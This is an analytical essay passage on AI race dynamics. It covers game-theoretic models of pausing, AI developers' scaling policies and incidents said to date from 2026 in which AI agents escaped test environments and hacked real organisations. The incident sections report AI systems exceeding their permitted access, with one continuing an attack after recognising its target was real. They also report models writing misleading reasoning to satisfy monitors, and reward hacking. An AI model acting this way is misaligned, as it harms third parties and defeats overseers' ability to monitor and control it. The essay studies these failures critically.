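The development of the atomic bomb is a well-known precedent. The physicist Edward Teller feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, and the United States went ahead with the first test, although Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that some worry remained until it was over. Both sides can cite this case. The physicists stopped to check, as Shah would expect, but they had a specific fear that they could settle with a calculation, and nobody has a comparable calculation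 for AGI.

### Grace's objection

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts argued that people in AI safety were far too ready to assume that nobody could slow AI down. If a kind of AI would probably destroy the world when used, she argued, it is worthless to the people who build it. She thought they might build it by accident, but that no deep economic force pushes them to.

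She then listed valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists paused some early experiments on recombinant DNA and drew up rules for the rest. Many countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification of people, though they have no explicit agreement to hold back and Grace thinks the technology would make them more competitive. She also listed nuclear power and geoengineering.

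In these cases, unlike Garfinkel's examples of slow adoption, people held back on purpose. The cases are good evidence against the idea that anything profitable is bound to happen, but weaker evidence about a race between great powers. A country that declined to clone people had little reason to fear that a rival would soon dominate it by cloning. Grace's list also includes nuclear weapons, with the caveat that they may not be useful, but several countries raced to build them.

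Grace's main argument is about the payoffs of racing. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), she pointed out that somebody can win an ordinary arms race, but the eventual winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she compared developers to cities that each drag a wooden horse through their gates because they fear a rival's horse is full of treasure. Developers are plainly racing, but that does not show that racing is good for them.

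A philosophy teacher who credits Grace with the idea worked it through in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Let *p* be the chance that a newly built superintelligence is misaligned and causes doom, *W* the value of winning, *B* the value of being beaten by a rival whose AI works, and *D* the size of the loss from doom. If both sides build, each has an even chance of getting there first. One side's payoffs are then:

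| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | (1 − *p*)*B* − *pD* |
| Build | (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | ½(1 − *p*)(*W* + *B*) − *pD* |

If the rival pauses, building is better than pausing only when *p* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10% when doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and it doesn't depend on how bad losing would be. Below the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, assuming that losing is at least as bad as winning is good. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if it is confident that the other will too.

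So Grace is right that the situation need not be a prisoner's dilemma. The model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) produces one, but that model measures a country's security only by its AI capability relative to its rival's. It treats strategic defeat as immediate and misalignment as a later problem, and so leaves the chance of doom out of its calculation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a two-player model to support the opposite conclusion, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

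In the right-hand column, where the rival builds, building is better than pausing at every *p* short of certainty, because the risk to the world is the same either way and the builder at least has a chance of winning. Grace's argument removes the incentive to build when the rival has paused, but a developer who fears that the rival will build still has a reason to build.

That result depends on the questionable assumption that *p* stays the same when both sides race. Suppose that *W* is 1, *B* is −1 and *D* is 9, and that a lone developer would run a 10% risk of doom. Pausing while the rival builds is then worth −1.8. If joining in makes both sides hurry and raises the risk above 20%, joining is worth less than pausing, and a selfish developer should stay out even though it expects to be beaten. But if being beaten is five times as bad as winning is good (*B* = −5), joining is the better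 choice until the risk reaches about 49%. Enmity matters here for much the same reason as in Armstrong's model.

The value of winning is also uncertain. A commenter on the post observed that reaching superintelligence quickly could let an individual in charge live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who thinks that way has a higher *W* and will accept more risk.

The two sides may not agree on *p* either. Suppose both think doom would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, but one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 5%. The first would pause if the other did. The second's estimate is below its threshold, so it builds regardless, and when the first sees this, it builds too.

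## What developers did as warning signs appeared, 2023 to 2026

In the race models, much depends on what each developer expects its rivals to do. From 2023, leading AI companies published policies on when they would hold back, and OpenAI and Anthropic later added terms about their competitors. In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. These policies and the reaction to the break-ins can be compared with what Shah and Ngo expected.

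### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy the policy, and that governments would see the danger clearly by the time it needed protections that no company could provide alone. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's.

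OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A "High" system makes existing routes to severe harm significantly worse, while a "Critical" system opens an unprecedented route to such harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promised to protect against the risks of a High system before deploying it, and to halt development of a Critical system until it had specified good enough protections.

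In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might relax these requirements if a rival released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and would then relax them only if it:

- judged that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledged the change;
- stayed more protective than the rival, and shared information to support that claim.

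If two developers both followed OpenAI's last condition, they could not undercut each other on safety as the teams in Armstrong's model do. But a single developer with no such rule could still lead all the others to lower their safety standards to just above its own.

The condition about overall risk assumes that once one dangerous system is available, another adds little danger. This makes most sense for misuse, because terrorists who can already get help from a rival developer's unprotected system gain little from a second one. But a second misaligned system could cause a disaster of its own.

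Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026 and dropped its unilateral promise to pause. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company blamed a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, it acted on what it expected its rivals to do.

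Anthropic's new policy still contains two promises to delay, both about "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay as needed to match them.

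This is close to the sensible strategy in a stag hunt. But neither promise applies when a close rival is careless, which is when competition most discourages caution. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic had another reason besides competition. It had expected its capability thresholds to produce agreement about the risks, but found it hard to tell when a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic thought this uncertainty weakened its case for action by other companies and governments. Ngo had predicted a similar difficulty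 for AGI, and the danger from biological weapons is probably easier to test for than misalignment.

Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and protections that a company might be unable to provide alone. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic withdrew a promise, which does not go as far as deploying a system it believed to be unsafe. But the withdrawal is good evidence that a company founded on concern about AI risk will not bind itself to stop while others continue.

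Shah had not expected such promises to last. He discussed them with Wiblin on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, in an interview recorded on 4 December 2025, less than three months before Anthropic's change. By then Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, but he spoke only for himself. He said a company that wants to get out of a public commitment will be able to, and pointed out that Anthropic had already softened some of the strong wording in its first policy.

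He thought this was good because views on what is safe keep changing. A few years earlier, people had wanted to train models on more alignment research so that the models could help with it. Now many would rather remove that material, partly so that a misaligned model does not learn how its developers plan to control it. Shah preferred that outside experts inspect what companies actually do and publish their findings. His 2019 argument relied on developers' self-interest, so it can hold even if their promises fail. But losing reliable promises still matters in a race where each side will hold back only if it trusts the other.

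### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The day before, OpenAI had described a separate escape, after which it paused an unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

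Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report, reports that an internal team had seen agents going online without permission about two months before the disclosure. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

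This is roughly the kind of serious but survivable failure that Shah expected to come first. The staff who saw the early signs underestimated them. Their mistake can be explained without a race between developers, and it fits Ngo's answer to Filan that developers do not understand what they are building.

OpenAI reacted much more strongly once the harm had reached another company. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also extended its monitoring, which added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored systems. OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

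OpenAI had a second reason to slow down because it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking, as it said on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. The 2025 framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified suitable protections, so a partial pause may have been enough to comply. OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections on 3 September, 27 days after the warning (*Safety overview*, 2026).

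The pause is some of the best evidence for the prudence objection. OpenAI, a leading developer, slowed down at considerable expense, apparently without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But the slowdown was brief and followed a public embarrassment. OpenAI also had legal reasons to be careful, since Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it that August and other states asked it to preserve documents. It was not deciding whether to deploy an AGI it knew to be misaligned, and no developer is known to have faced that decision.

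Some of OpenAI's caution was about people misusing the model. OpenAI planned to give only a group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first. That would make it harder for criminals to use them, but it would do little to stop a misaligned model running inside OpenAI.

Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its hacking tests that day. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything. SecurityWeek later reported a fourth incident.

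Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, it had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and it had asked them to break into a fictional target. It saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. But one model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Another noted in its written reasoning that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. The newest of the three models stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic found this encouraging but warned against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

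At least a month later, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning that "misalignment of this severity was present". In 2019, Shah's interviewers had worried that developers might explain away a failure like this. Anthropic's first account tended to do this, but the company kept investigating and reached a more serious view, much as Shah had predicted. The failure of its own checks is more worrying. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

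Both companies tightened security and looked for causes. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for succeeding by methods it had not intended, which can reinforce the behaviour. Anthropic tried to remove training tasks that encouraged misbehaviour, but said the problem was getting harder as models advanced. Neither company waited for a full solution. OpenAI released Astra, and Anthropic resumed its tests under new rules after moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, as ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports. In Shah's example of fairness, developers had also gone ahead without a full solution.

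### Why holding back a release may not be enough

A research model that OpenAI used only internally did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Shah told 80,000 Hours that misalignment is more dangerous in internal deployment than in public deployment. Inside the company, a model may have broad permissions and access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), which a customer's copy does not have. Tests run just before a public release therefore do little to reduce the internal risk, because staff may already have been using the model for some time.

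Anthropic's 2026 policy describes how an AI that does much of the work inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. A promise not to release a dangerous system would not prevent this interference.

Such a promise also removes less competitive pressure than it seems to. A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up sales but can still use the model to speed up its own research and get further ahead. Its rivals may not know what it has, and Fudenberg and Koh found that such secrecy can make pacing harder to sustain.

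Shah also said that commercial pressure to launch new models as soon as possible gives staff a strong incentive to make pre-launch tests quick. Staff can ask for more time, but only a limited amount. Shah would rather test earlier models and set the danger thresholds low enough to leave a margin, because capabilities grow fairly smoothly from one model to the next.

He made an exception for a model's tendency to misbehave, which could change a lot between versions because small changes late in training can have large effects. This qualifies his 2019 optimism, since a well-behaved model may have a badly behaved successor even if capabilities improve gradually.

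A listener asked Shah whether his team could veto a dangerous deployment, and he said its role was advisory. If he thinks something is wrong, he tells his manager, who can recommend against a launch, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule that recommendation. Shah disliked the question because it implied that the safety team and the company were opponents, and he saw his job as giving decision-makers the right information. OpenAI's leaders can also reject their safety group's advice, and at Anthropic the chief executive and one other officer normally make the final judgement on risk. The decision to act on a warning sign therefore rests with a few executives who also answer for their company's commercial success.

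Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones.

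OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The sources were anonymous, so it is hard to know how widely their colleagues share these fears, but Anthropic made the same point as Shah. If the companies used their most powerful models only internally, they would look cautious, but much of the danger from misalignment would remain.

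Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. In December 2025, Shah guessed that reading models' written reasoning would remain useful for another four or five years. OpenAI's new monitoring relies partly on this method, though it also inspects activity inside the model. If the sources are right, people have caught some AIs deceiving them before a catastrophe, as Shah expected in 2019, but reading their reasoning, one of the best ways to catch them, may stop being useful sooner than he hoped.

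### Calls to slow down together

Ngo expected clear warning signs to make coordination easier, and the break-ins did lead to some coordination. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, Anthropic urged other developers to do the same, and Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked a real system during testing. Companies gave up little by cooperating in this way, since they can look for security failures without falling behind their competitors. Even so, Anthropic praised OpenAI's openness and then listed ways its own incidents compared favourably.

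Agreeing to slow down would be a much bigger sacrifice for developers. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on pacing the development of the most advanced AI, and the head of the company's alignment work warned that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. In February, Anthropic had complained that discussion of safety had gained little traction in the federal government.

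The break-ins probably contributed to this change, but the companies' models were also improving quickly, which would have alarmed people anyway. Such statements are also weak evidence of how a company would behave. A company that would slow down if its rivals did has good reason to call for a general limit, but so does one that hopes its rivals will slow down while it quietly continues. Anthropic asked for pacing that was "coordinated" and "verifiable", and verification would expose a company that quietly continued.

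Shah thought the biggest obstacle to a global pause was that people do not agree that AI would take over the world. He said good scientific evidence would help most, though he doubted it would ever point to a takeover. He was unimpressed by the examples of scheming available in 2025 because none resembled a competent AI pursuing an ambitious goal of its own. Anthropic reported no such goal in the three incidents it first disclosed, so someone who shares Shah's view could take the break-ins seriously and still see no need for a pause.
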